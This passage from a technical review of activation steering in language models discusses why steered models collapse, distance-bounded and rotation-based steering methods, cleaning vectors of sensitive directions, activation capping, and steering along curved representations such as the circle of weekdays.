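Most neurons probably fail for the simpler reason that they have little influence on the behaviour. Liu tested 1,200 neurons and found none that would make a model answer in JSON, a structured data format. Wu, Zhao and Chen clamped the neurons most selective for a concept, which damaged the text without producing the concept.

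### Why Gemma-3 collapses early

Liu attributes Gemma-3's low ceiling to how concentrated its activations are. The usual measure is the participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same spread. It is 1 if everything lies along one dimension and equals the full width of the activation if the spread is even. The ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each dimension's share of the total.

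Gemma-3's median participation ratio is 1.1, so one dimension holds about 95% of the activation's squared length. This dimension may carry very little information. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), a few huge entries can dominate an activation's length while barely changing from one text to another. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model. Its activations for unrelated factual sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.988, compared with 0.686 in a Llama model.

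A rough calculation shows why this could make the model fragile. If one dimension holds 95% of an activation's squared length, the other dimensions together have √0.05, or about 0.22, of its total length. A push with g = 0.31 is then about 1.4 times as long as everything outside the dominant dimension. The Qwen and Llama models collapse at a similar multiple, so Gemma-3 may tolerate about as much disturbance to the informative part of its activations as they do.

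The calculation also suggests that concentration matters only when it is extreme. Phi-3.5-mini has a participation ratio of 5.4, lower than any of the Qwen or Llama models, but it collapses at a typical 1.38. With a participation ratio of 5.4, removing the largest dimension leaves at least three quarters of the activation's length. Mistral's ratio is 184, and its collapse point is only slightly higher, at 1.79. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between participation ratio and collapse point is 0.67, which isn't statistically significant with so few models. The link therefore depends heavily on Gemma-3.

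In Jeong's experiments, steering made Gemma-3 repetitive, as Liu's results would suggest, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also broke down, so the results don't fit a simple ranking of model families by fragility. The Llama model's perplexity rose from about 15 to 1,870 as the relative strength increased from 0.005 to 0.05. Jeong added the vector at every layer, so the changes could add up to far more than 5% of the activation's length, and a limit calculated for one layer doesn't apply.

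The argument that Gemma-3 has almost no usable range also has a gap. Liu measured the triggers near 0.3 in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma-3. If the informative part of Gemma-3's activations is so short, a well-chosen vector might also produce the behaviour at a much lower relative strength, so the range would be narrow in absolute terms but not empty. Izawa and colleagues' results suggest this, since they raised trait scores to the maximum in the larger Gemma 3 12B without any drop in coherence.

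## Keeping steered activations close to normal ones

Relative strength roughly predicts where a model collapses but doesn't explain why. The popular explanation is that steering pushes activations off-distribution. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds its theory on this idea, assuming that the rest of the network decodes an activation less reliably the further steering moves it from natural ones. Other researchers have used the same idea to design gentler forms of steering. If the explanation is right, keeping activations close to natural ones should allow stronger steering before the text collapses.

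### Measuring distance from normal

The change in an activation's length and the angle it turns through don't take account of how natural activations are spread out. Mahalanobis distance does, by dividing the movement in each direction by the amount that natural activations vary in that direction. When the variations in different directions are independent, the formula is

distance = √( (x₁ − m₁)² ÷ s₁² + (x₂ − m₂)² ÷ s₂² + … )

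where x is the steered activation, m is the average natural activation and s is the standard deviation in each direction.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations that average (30, 30), with a standard deviation of 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second. A researcher takes an activation at the average and pushes it five units along either the first direction or the second.

| Measure | Push to (35, 30) | Push to (30, 35) |
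|---|---|---|
| Length (originally 42.4) | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| Angle from the original | 4.4° | 4.4° |
| Mahalanobis distance from the average | 0.5 | 5 |

Measuring length and angle doesn't distinguish these pushes. But if the activations follow a normal distribution in each direction, 88% lie more than 0.5 from the average, and only about four in a million lie more than 5 from it. The first push produces an ordinary activation and the second an extreme one.

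### Steering up to a limit

In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) used Mahalanobis distance to choose the coefficient for each token. They collected activations from prompts on which the model already showed the target behaviour, and drew a boundary that contains 95% of them. Their method applies the largest coefficient that keeps the steered activation inside the boundary. If the steering vector's line misses the region, the method stops at the point on the line closest to it.

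In the two-dimensional example, the boundary would lie at a distance of about 2.45. The method would allow a push from the average of up to 24.5 units in the first direction but only 2.45 in the second.

Vogels and colleagues tested their method on six models and seven datasets, most of them multiple-choice or classification tasks. On their index of steering performance, it averaged about 0.38 across the models, compared with 0.20 for a fixed coefficient of 1.5. They also report that it best balanced steering performance and perplexity. But they compared it only with fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5, so we can learn little from the results about very strong steering.

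The distance also leaves out some directions. Estimating it in thousands of dimensions would take too many samples, so Vogels and colleagues first compress the activations to the directions in which they vary most. An activation can therefore pass the test while being far off-distribution in a discarded direction. In the example, compressing to one dimension would discard the second direction, where the push was extreme.

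A simpler way to avoid overshooting is to fix where each activation ends up along the steering direction, much as clamping does for a feature. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares this with adding a fixed vector. As the coefficient rose, activations with a set target moved only slightly further along the direction. Adding a fixed vector moved them about three times as much for honesty and orders of magnitude more for compassion.

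### Rotating the activation

Rotation methods turn the activation towards the steering direction without changing its length. The steered activation is

r × (γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

where r is the original length, s is the steering direction, u is the direction of the rest of the activation, at right angles to s, and γ is the chosen cosine between the steered activation and s.

For example, if an activation of length 10 is at right angles to s, rotating it to a cosine of 0.6 with s gives it 6 units along s and shrinks its original component from 10 units to 8. Plain addition reaches the same angle by adding 7.5 units along s and keeping all 10 of the original units, which makes the activation 12.5 units long.

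In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether keeping an activation's length fixed is useful. They steered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models (1 to 70 billion parameters) towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic language, intervening at one layer three quarters of the way through each model. They compared six methods that differ in how they handle angle and length.

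A simple classifier trained on whole activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct identified positive sentiment with 92.5% accuracy on one dataset. Scaling every activation to length 1 left the accuracy at 92.4%, while a classifier given only the length scored 53.4%, close to guessing. The pattern held for every model and dataset tested, which suggests that the models represent concepts such as sentiment mainly in the direction of activations and supports steering by angle.

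Activation lengths vary naturally, with a standard deviation of 11% to 16% of the average for generated tokens in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, so steering doesn't have to keep the length fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore rotated activations to a set angle and then multiplied their length by a number between 0.9 and 1.2. They measured damage as the factor by which steering raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, where 1 means no change. The task gain is the average improvement in the target behaviour, in percentage points.

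| Target cosine γ | Perplexity ratio, length × 0.9 | Perplexity ratio, length unchanged | Perplexity ratio, length × 1.2 | Task gain, length unchanged | Task gain, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

Under strong steering, a longer activation does less damage, even though its length is further from the original. At a cosine of 0.7, the longest setting tested, 1.2 times the original length, had the lowest perplexity in every comparison. An even longer activation may work better.

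But the extra length hardly widens the usable range. At a cosine of 0.7, perplexity is still more than 80 times its normal value, so the text is probably useless at either length. From a cosine of 0.3 to 0.5, the damage grows about fourfold even with the longer activation, while the task gain rises by little more than one point. By Liu's angle formula, these two cosines correspond to relative strengths of about 0.31 and 0.58 for an activation that starts at right angles to the steering direction. Louapre's Eiffel Tower model also lost much of its fluency at a relative strength of 0.57.

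Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. This is doubtful because of normalisation: scaling an activation from 10 to 12 units doesn't change the next block's input. It does make that block's output smaller relative to the residual stream, so the extra length may help by limiting how much later blocks can alter the stream when they respond badly to an unusual input.

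However, they also found that adding a fixed vector and then restoring the original length gave behaviour and perplexity close to those of plain addition. How much length matters may therefore depend on whether every token is forced to the same angle. In Llama and Qwen, the first token of a prompt can have a far longer activation than the others, so a fixed vector barely turns it, whereas steering to a set target cosine turns it as far as the rest.

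Keeping the length of activations fixed didn't guarantee stability. Turning every activation by the same angle and adding a vector then restoring the original length both preserve length exactly, but turning raised perplexity far more under strong steering. These perplexities measure how well a steered model predicts someone else's text. They are an imperfect guide to the model's own writing, since Izawa and colleagues found that perplexity doesn't always reflect a loss of coherence.

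### COAST

Rotation takes the shortest path to the target angle, which may not be the least disruptive one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, designed a method called COAST to find a better destination. After scaling activations to length 1, it considers every activation x of length 1 that has the chosen cosine with the steering direction. Among these, it looks for the one with the smallest value of

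collateral damage = average of (f · (x − h))²

Here h is the original activation, and f runs over natural activations, taken from 100,000 tokens of web text. The dot product f · (x − h) measures how much steering changes the activation's match with f. If natural activations were spread evenly in all directions, plain rotation would give the best x.

This weighting is almost the reverse of Mahalanobis distance. With the same standard deviations of 10 and 1, but activations centred on zero, COAST's formula penalizes a five-unit move in the first direction 100 times as much as the same move in the second. Mahalanobis distance treats the first move as the smaller one. It measures whether natural activations reach the destination, while COAST's formula measures how much the move disturbs the directions that natural activations use most.

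Nguyen and colleagues tested four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models against refusal and measured how often this succeeded, as well as the models' accuracy on small versions of six standard benchmarks. In Gemma 2 9B, plain addition reduced accuracy by 10% to 20% at moderate success rates. Angular Steering, which rotates activations within one fixed plane, preserved accuracy but rarely succeeded. At equal success rates, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain addition.

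Ordinary rotation did almost as well as COAST. Averaged over steering strengths, their accuracies differed by at most about 0.3 percentage points in any of the four models, and their success rates by about two points. Most of COAST's advantage over addition must therefore come from something it shares with rotation, not from its weighting. The weighting may add little because COAST, as tested, takes only a single small step away from the rotated activation.

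The experiment also involved gentler steering than the range of angles suggests. Nguyen and colleagues set each token's target cosine by multiplying the absolute value of its existing cosine by a number between −1 and 1. So steering could weaken or reverse an activation's alignment with the refusal direction, but never increase the alignment's magnitude. The plain additions had no such limit. COAST may preserve accuracy well at these strengths, but the test can't show whether it postpones collapse under strong steering.

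In Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy fell as collateral damage rose on all six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. However, each data point came from a different steering setting, and stronger steering both raises the damage score and lowers accuracy. The magnitude of the intervention might therefore have predicted accuracy just as well.

### Removing the most sensitive directions

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) changed the steering vector instead of how it moves activations. They suspected that a small part of each vector points in directions to which the model is extremely sensitive, and that this part causes much of the trouble.

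To find these directions, they chose a token that should begin a successful answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The loss is the negative log-probability of that token. They then calculated the loss's curvature, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the steering vector changes in each direction. Along a direction of high curvature, even a small change in the vector can greatly alter the prediction. They estimated the 15 most sensitive directions from 12 prompts and subtracted the vector's components along them:

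cleaned vector = v − (the part of v in the 15 most sensitive directions)

This usually removed 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Removing 4%, for example, shortens the vector by 2% and turns it by about 11.5 degrees.

Cleaning the vector is a small change, but the cleaned vector outperformed the plain one in all 25 combinations of task, model and layer in which Azizi and colleagues generated answers. In one layer of Mistral 7B, the sentiment score was 0.97 with the cleaned vector and 0.67 with the plain one, on a scale from −1 to 1.

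The goal of the refusal experiments was to make models decline harmful requests more often. The experiments used a coefficient of 5 and 50 requests per setting. Ranges in the table cover results from different layers.

| Model | Refusals without steering | Plain vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral 7B, one layer | 52% | 68% | 88% |

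The plain vector often had the opposite of its intended effect, while the cleaned one increased refusals in all three models. The Mistral figures come from a judge model because the automatic check the researchers used for the other two models relied largely on stock phrases and missed many of Mistral's refusals.

A vector that strengthens refusal can also make a model decline harmless requests. At a coefficient of 1, Qwen's false refusals rose from 4% to 16% with the plain vector and to 11% with the cleaned one. At a coefficient of 2, Qwen fully refused 53% of harmless requests with the plain vector and 6% with the cleaned one, but most of its answers with the cleaned vector gave only partial help. Qwen reached its high refusal rates on harmful requests at a coefficient of 5, where the effect on harmless requests could be considerably worse.

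The evidence on coherence is less direct. In Llama, at a coefficient of 3, cleaning the vector reduced the divergence between steered and unsteered next-token predictions by a factor of three to four. Steering towards refusal with only the sensitive part, at a coefficient of 5, made 70% to 100% of answers incoherent, but Azizi and colleagues had scaled that part up to the length of a full vector. In one Llama vector, the sensitive part holds 2.6% of the squared length, so this scaling would make it about six times longer. The result shows that the sensitive directions can make text incoherent, but not that the small amount of them in an ordinary vector does.

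This study still gives the best evidence of a wider usable range, because the cleaned vector produced the intended behaviour at strengths where the plain one failed. Both interventions had almost the same magnitude, so weaker steering can't explain the improvement. But the study tested generated answers at only one coefficient per task, and the scores measured the behaviour rather than coherence, so the new upper limit is unknown.

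### Capping activations within their usual range

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, intervened only when an activation left its usual range. They computed a direction from the average of many role-played characters to the model's ordinary assistant persona. Low values along this direction indicate that the model is drifting into another persona. Activation capping sets a minimum value τ:

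h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If τ is 10 and an activation has a value of 7, capping adds 3 units. If the value is 12, nothing changes.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of values from a large sample of the model's own answers, both in its usual persona and in other roles. Capping worked only when they applied it to several layers at once. They used eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that used personas to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. It didn't lower performance on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these same measures, so the balance between reducing harmful responses and preserving performance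 may be slightly worse on new tests.

Adding a fixed vector along the same direction was riskier. Steering Llama and Gemma far from the assistant persona made them write in a mystical, theatrical style, and at high enough strengths output quality degraded.

Capping stays within the upper limit on steering strength instead of raising it. It can restore a typical amount of a trait, but it can't produce more of the trait than the model normally shows. It also controls only one direction per layer, so an activation with a normal value along that direction may still be unusual along others.

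### Whether unusual activations cause the collapse

This evidence is consistent with off-distribution activations causing collapse, but does not establish that they do. Stronger steering moves activations further and also makes them more unusual, and either change could cause the collapse. The success of Vogels and colleagues' method does not separate these explanations, because staying inside the boundary also limits how far activations can move. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports more natural outputs when steering follows a curve fitted to natural activations, but following the curve also changes the direction in which activations move.

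A better test would compare pushes of equal length that lead to more and less natural activations. Aparin and Gaintseva ran a similar test. They rotated activations to a target cosine with the steering direction, then turned the part perpendicular to that direction by about 11 degrees, keeping the length and cosine fixed. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when they turned it in random directions, and by 32% to 43% when they turned it in the directions along which natural activations vary most.

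That is the opposite of what Mahalanobis distance would suggest, which treats movement in high-variance directions as small. The result fits COAST's weighting better, although each figure comes from only two experimental settings. A model may respond strongly to these directions because they carry information when it processes ordinary text. If so, an activation could stay well within the natural range and still give later layers the wrong information about the prompt.

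Azizi and colleagues found almost no overlap between their 15 most sensitive directions and the 15 in which activations varied most, about as little as between two random sets, so high variance doesn't explain everything either. They didn't check whether natural activations hardly vary along the sensitive directions. If so, even a small push along these directions would be far off-distribution, and removing them would work for the reason the hypothesis gives. Otherwise, the model's sensitivity to a direction matters more than how unusual the activation is.

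## Days of the week: steering across a circle

Nearly all the methods described so far assume that a concept has one direction, and they change how steering moves activations along it. But some concepts have no single direction. For example, language models arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle, so the direction from Monday to Tuesday differs from the direction from Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering in a straight line from one day to another moves activations off the circle, whatever the steering coefficient.

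### Where the circles come from

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one direction. They grouped sparse-autoencoder features with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. In GPT-2, the radius varied with how strongly the group was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

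To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average over all the problems. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a problem about the other day. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 problems, even though it also has the circle.

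The circles probably come from patterns in ordinary text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry determines the circular shape in word embeddings, a simpler model that gives each word one vector. The shape can survive without the sentences that mention two months together. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports circular representations for other ordered data too.

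*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that Llama 3.1 8B finds its answers by addition rather than by moving around the circle. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition happens around layer 18. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, the circle of answers can be found reliably only from about layers 22 to 25. Steering on that circle in a late layer therefore changes an answer the model has already worked out.

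### Seven days on a unit circle

A small example shows what a straight push does. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, about 51.4° apart, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154.3°. Steering from Monday towards Thursday gives

h = Monday + α(Thursday − Monday)

The activation is at Monday when α = 0 and at Thursday when α = 1.

| α | Length of the activation | Direction, in days after Monday | Nearest day by direction |
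|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | Monday |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.23 | Monday |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.50 | Tuesday and Wednesday equally |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 2.77 | Thursday |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | Thursday |
| 2 | 2.93 | 3.17 | Thursday |
| 5 | 8.78 | 3.22 | Thursday |
| 20 | 38.02 | 3.24 | Thursday |

At moderate strength, the activation ends up inside the circle. The midpoint of the line has the right direction, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but a radius of only 0.22. Suppose that later layers score each day by six times the dot product of its position with the activation, and that all other words together have a fixed score of 2. At the point on the circle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, softmax then gives each of those days a probability of 48% and the other words 1.6%. At the midpoint of the line, Tuesday and Wednesday get 19% each and the other words get 41%, because the smaller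 radius lowers both days' scores so much that unrelated words can become more likely.

The straight line also passes the days in between more quickly. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for only 29% of the line, from α = 0.36 to α = 0.64, compared with two thirds of the path around the circle.

At high strength, the activation ends up outside the circle. As α grows, its length increases without limit and its direction approaches that of the steering vector, which corresponds to 3.25 days after Monday. Friday would become the nearest day only beyond 3.5 days, so stronger steering never moves the activation from Thursday to Friday.

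The limit is always a quarter of a circle, or 1.75 days, past the halfway point between the two days. For a push from Monday through Tuesday, the limit is 0.5 + 1.75 = 2.25 days past Monday. This push reaches Wednesday's direction only at α ≈ 5, where the activation is four times its natural length, and it never reaches Thursday's.

In this two-dimensional example, restoring the activation's length after each push would return it to the circle, but it would still never reach Friday. Normalisation in a real model wouldn't return it to the circle, because it rescales the whole activation and the circle is only part of it. A method that rotated activations within the circle's plane could reach every day of the week, if the researcher knew the plane.

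### Llama's answers along straight and curved paths

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, reports the main experiment on this problem. It compares straight paths with curved ones in Llama 3.1 8B, using simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. A typical question is "What day is two days after Monday?"

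Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the activation at each question's last token in layer 28 of 32 and compressed it to 64 principal components. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, such as "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday". Then they drew a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through these averages in order. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and has two ends for letters and ages.

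They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. For days of the week, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. When the model answers correctly, most of the probability not on the correct day goes to neighbouring days, so the average outputs form a loop too.

Distances between days along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, with a correlation of 0.99. Straight-line distances between activations matched less well, with a correlation of 0.89 for weekdays and only 0.36 for ages.

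To steer from one day to another, the researchers took 50 points along the curve and 50 along the straight line between the same two averages. They substituted each point for the model's activation on 16 questions and averaged the resulting next-token probabilities.

Probability moved from each day to the next in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens had more probability than any single value of the concept. An interactive demonstration in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows this for a path from Monday to Friday.

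The unit-circle example explains the unrelated tokens, but Tuesday and Wednesday should still each lead briefly in it. In Llama, the averages for the seven days can differ along as many as six dimensions. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday may lack whatever distinguishes Tuesday and Wednesday outside the plane of the circle, which would explain why the path can skip them.

### How natural the outputs are

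The naturalness score measures how far the steered outputs stray from the curve of normal outputs. If p is the steered output and q is a point on that curve, the distance between them is

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

with one term for each possible answer. This is the Bhattacharyya distance. It is 0 when p and q are identical and grows as they overlap less. Wurgaft and colleagues use the nearest q for each of the 50 points and add up the distances, so a lower score means more natural outputs.

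For example, suppose normal outputs include even splits between neighbouring days but never between Monday and Thursday. A steered output that is half Monday and half Tuesday then has a distance of 0. One that is half Monday and half Thursday has a distance of 0.35, because the nearest normal output is entirely Monday or entirely Thursday, and the negative natural logarithm of √0.5 is 0.35.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path | Ratio |
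|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

The curved path gave more natural outputs in every task. For weekdays, though, the straight path did little damage in absolute terms. Its total over 50 outputs was 0.93, and three outputs split evenly between Monday and Thursday would add up to more than that. Most of the path must therefore give fairly normal outputs. A third of the pairs in the average are neighbouring days, for which the straight line hardly leaves the circle. In the unit-circle example, it stays at least 0.90 from the centre for these pairs, so distant pairs probably give less natural outputs than the average suggests.

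For ages, the straight path's average distance is 0.27 per point, close to the 0.35 that an even split between distant values would give. The curved path averages 0.10, so some of its outputs are unnatural too.

### A difference in how much each method replaces

The two methods differ in how much of the activation they replace, as well as in the shape of the path. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's entire activation at the last token in the straight-line condition, but only its 64 principal components in the curved condition. This could explain some of the difference in naturalness, and it could favour either method. Replacing the entire activation removes information specific to the question, but it also ensures that no part of the old answer remains.

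*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) ran the same four tasks with both paths confined to 64 components, and the curved path's advantage almost disappeared. Its weekday scores, which use a different scale, were 0.1014 for the straight path and 0.1011 for the curved one. The straight path scored slightly better on months and ages, and the curved path on letters.

This is weaker evidence against curved steering than it seems, because neither path made the model produce weekdays often enough to show which route is better. At the end of a path, the target day had an average probability of 4.9%, and a day of the week was the most likely token at only 4% to 5% of the points. Wurgaft and colleagues also changed only 64 components in their curved condition, but their model gave clear weekday answers. The reason for this difference is unknown.

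Oozeer and colleagues also tested a path that needs neither labelled averages nor a known order. They trained a small network to map activations so that distances between them matched distances between the model's outputs, then looked for the shortest path by that measure. Steering along this path replaced the whole activation. It did best on weekdays, where its score of 0.0085 was about a twelfth of that for either of the other paths, and on months. On letters and ages it reached the target more reliably than the others but produced the least natural outputs along the way. The method changed both the path and how much of the activation was replaced. Separating the two effects would require testing a straight line that replaces the whole activation under the same conditions, which Oozeer and colleagues list as a follow-up.

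### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with a path along the curve of normal outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The search began from a straight line and adjusted ten control points until the model's outputs matched 20 target outputs as closely as possible. It was not constrained to follow the activation curve.

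The resulting paths bent towards that curve anyway. Their R², which is 1 if every point lies exactly on the curve, was between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages it was 0.47, compared with 0.24. This is good evidence that the shape matters to the model's outputs, since the search targeted only outputs. This test also avoids the mismatch between replacing 64 components and replacing everything.

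In the searches for months, letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty on activations whose length differed from that of the endpoints. They wanted to keep the search away from a region of unusually long activations, which they call a "high-norm shortcut". If such activations can produce the desired outputs, then natural outputs can come from unnatural activations, at least for a single token.

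### A word grid and a video model

The same pattern appeared on a two-dimensional surface. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a sequence of 2,048 words, produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares. The model learned which words were neighbours from this sequence alone, and its activations formed a curved sheet with the grid's layout. Steering along the sheet could change the horizontal position with almost no change in the vertical position, whereas straight paths jumped from one end to the other.

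The video model was a small neural network trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. Along a curved path between two positions, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill, but along a straight path the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. These frames are more convincing evidence than the close match between the activations and the model's "output" probabilities for each position, because the researchers calculated those probabilities from distances between activations, which partly guarantees a match.

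### Seven spokes

A smooth curve can pass through the averages for the seven days even if the points between them don't mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether those points are meaningful in *Spokes, not a Ring*, using Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activation for the day around the circle in equal steps, starting at layer 2, and measured the change at layer 28 and in the output.

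The model responded in jumps. A small step around the circle had 3.7 times as much effect between two days as it did at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 28, the output changed smoothly, as in the manifold steering study. That smoothness may therefore come from steering close to the output, where few layers remain to push an intermediate activation towards one day or another.

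Gupta and colleagues also looked for text that would place activations between two days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are at least 44° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

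Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along a separate late-versus-early direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but outside the weekday circle.

Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps between days either, although a circle of continuous values would suggest an activation partway between the two. As the wording became less certain, activations mostly stayed on the spoke of one of the days and moved towards the centre, though the spokes of neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly. For an even split, the average radius was 21% to 27% smaller than for a definite statement. This fits Olah's definition of linear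 representation, in which length can represent the model's confidence. A similar pattern appears in Llama 3.1 70B, which Wurgaft and colleagues asked about additions of up to 20 days. Larger additions made the model less certain and gave a series of separate circles.

On this reading, the midpoint of a straight path from Monday to Thursday represents very little confidence in any day. This agrees with the 41% for other words in the unit-circle example.

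In web text, too, activations formed seven clusters with little between them after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that the preceding words caused for all seven days alike. This complicates the explanation for why curved steering works. If natural activations lie only around the seven days, the curved path also crosses the gaps between them. It may do better mainly because it passes through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way to Thursday. A path of three straight pieces joining neighbouring days would pass through them too, so comparing it with the smooth curve would show how much the curvature itself contributes.

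The evidence for separate states has limits. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, and the names of the days account for part of the pattern. The days of the week are also an unusually favourable case because there are only seven. Colours or ages might behave more like a continuous curve.

### What remains untested at high strength

The manifold steering study supports the unit-circle example's account of moderate strength but provides little evidence about what happens outside the circle. Both of its paths run between two natural averages, which corresponds to α from 0 to 1, so it doesn't test extreme coefficients. It also replaces activations, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to whatever is already there. If the model's answer was Saturday, for example, adding the Monday-to-Thursday vector would start from a different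 place.

Engels and colleagues moved the day's activation in layer 5 of Mistral 7B to every angle, at up to twice the circle's normal radius, and concluded that the angle determines which day the model uses. The spokes found by Gupta and colleagues continue to at least 1.6 times the radius. So a Thursday activation can be moderately longer than normal and still represent Thursday. In the unit-circle example, however, a straight push reaches twice the radius at only α ≈ 1.5.

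Making activations much longer doesn't always ruin a one-token answer. Feucht and colleagues steered the intermediate sum in Llama by changing its position on several number circles at ten times the natural radius, and the answers still moved towards the intended day or month. But the researchers chose the correct angle for each target separately, which a fixed steering vector can't do. On synthetic data, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that steering in a straight line moves points further from a curved surface as the strength increases, but this doesn't show at what strength a language model's text would break down.

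All four language tasks in the manifold steering study have single-token answers, so none of them can detect the loops and invented facts that appear in longer text. The method also needs examples labelled with the right value and an order in which to connect them. The calendar gives the order for weekdays, but nobody has a comparable list for refusal or sycophancy. Some evidence suggests curvature in personality traits, and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports it for numerical beliefs.

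## Curved representations of traits and numerical beliefs

The evidence that representations are curved, and that steering along the curve works better, is much weaker for traits such as power-seeking and sadness than for days of the week. The clearest case that doesn't involve the calendar is a number task, in which steering in a straight line also changed something the researchers wanted to keep fixed.

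### The mean and spread of a number list

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random whole numbers between 0 and 999 and recorded its predictions for the next number. Each list came from a normal distribution with a particular mean and standard deviation (spread). The model has a separate token for each of these numbers, so its next-token probabilities form a histogram that researchers can compare with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the histogram closely matched the true distribution. Sarfati and colleagues treat the histogram as the model's belief about the distribution.

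One experiment collected activations for two sets of number lists. The first set had a spread of 100 and nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The second had a mean of 500 and spreads from 20 to 200. The activations for each set formed a smooth curve, and the two curves were roughly at right angles. Activations from models in two other families formed similar shapes.

Although the representations lie on a curve, a linear classifier identified which of the nine means a list had with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a classifier trained to distinguish 300 from 350 did worse on pairs of means further along the curve. The direction that separates neighbouring means changes along the curve, so no single direction separates them across the whole range.

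To steer the mean of a model's predictions from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues added half the difference between the average last-layer activations for means of 700 and 300. As the mean approached 500, the spread of the predictions grew well beyond 100. When they instead followed a curve through the average activations for the means in between, the spread stayed close to 100.

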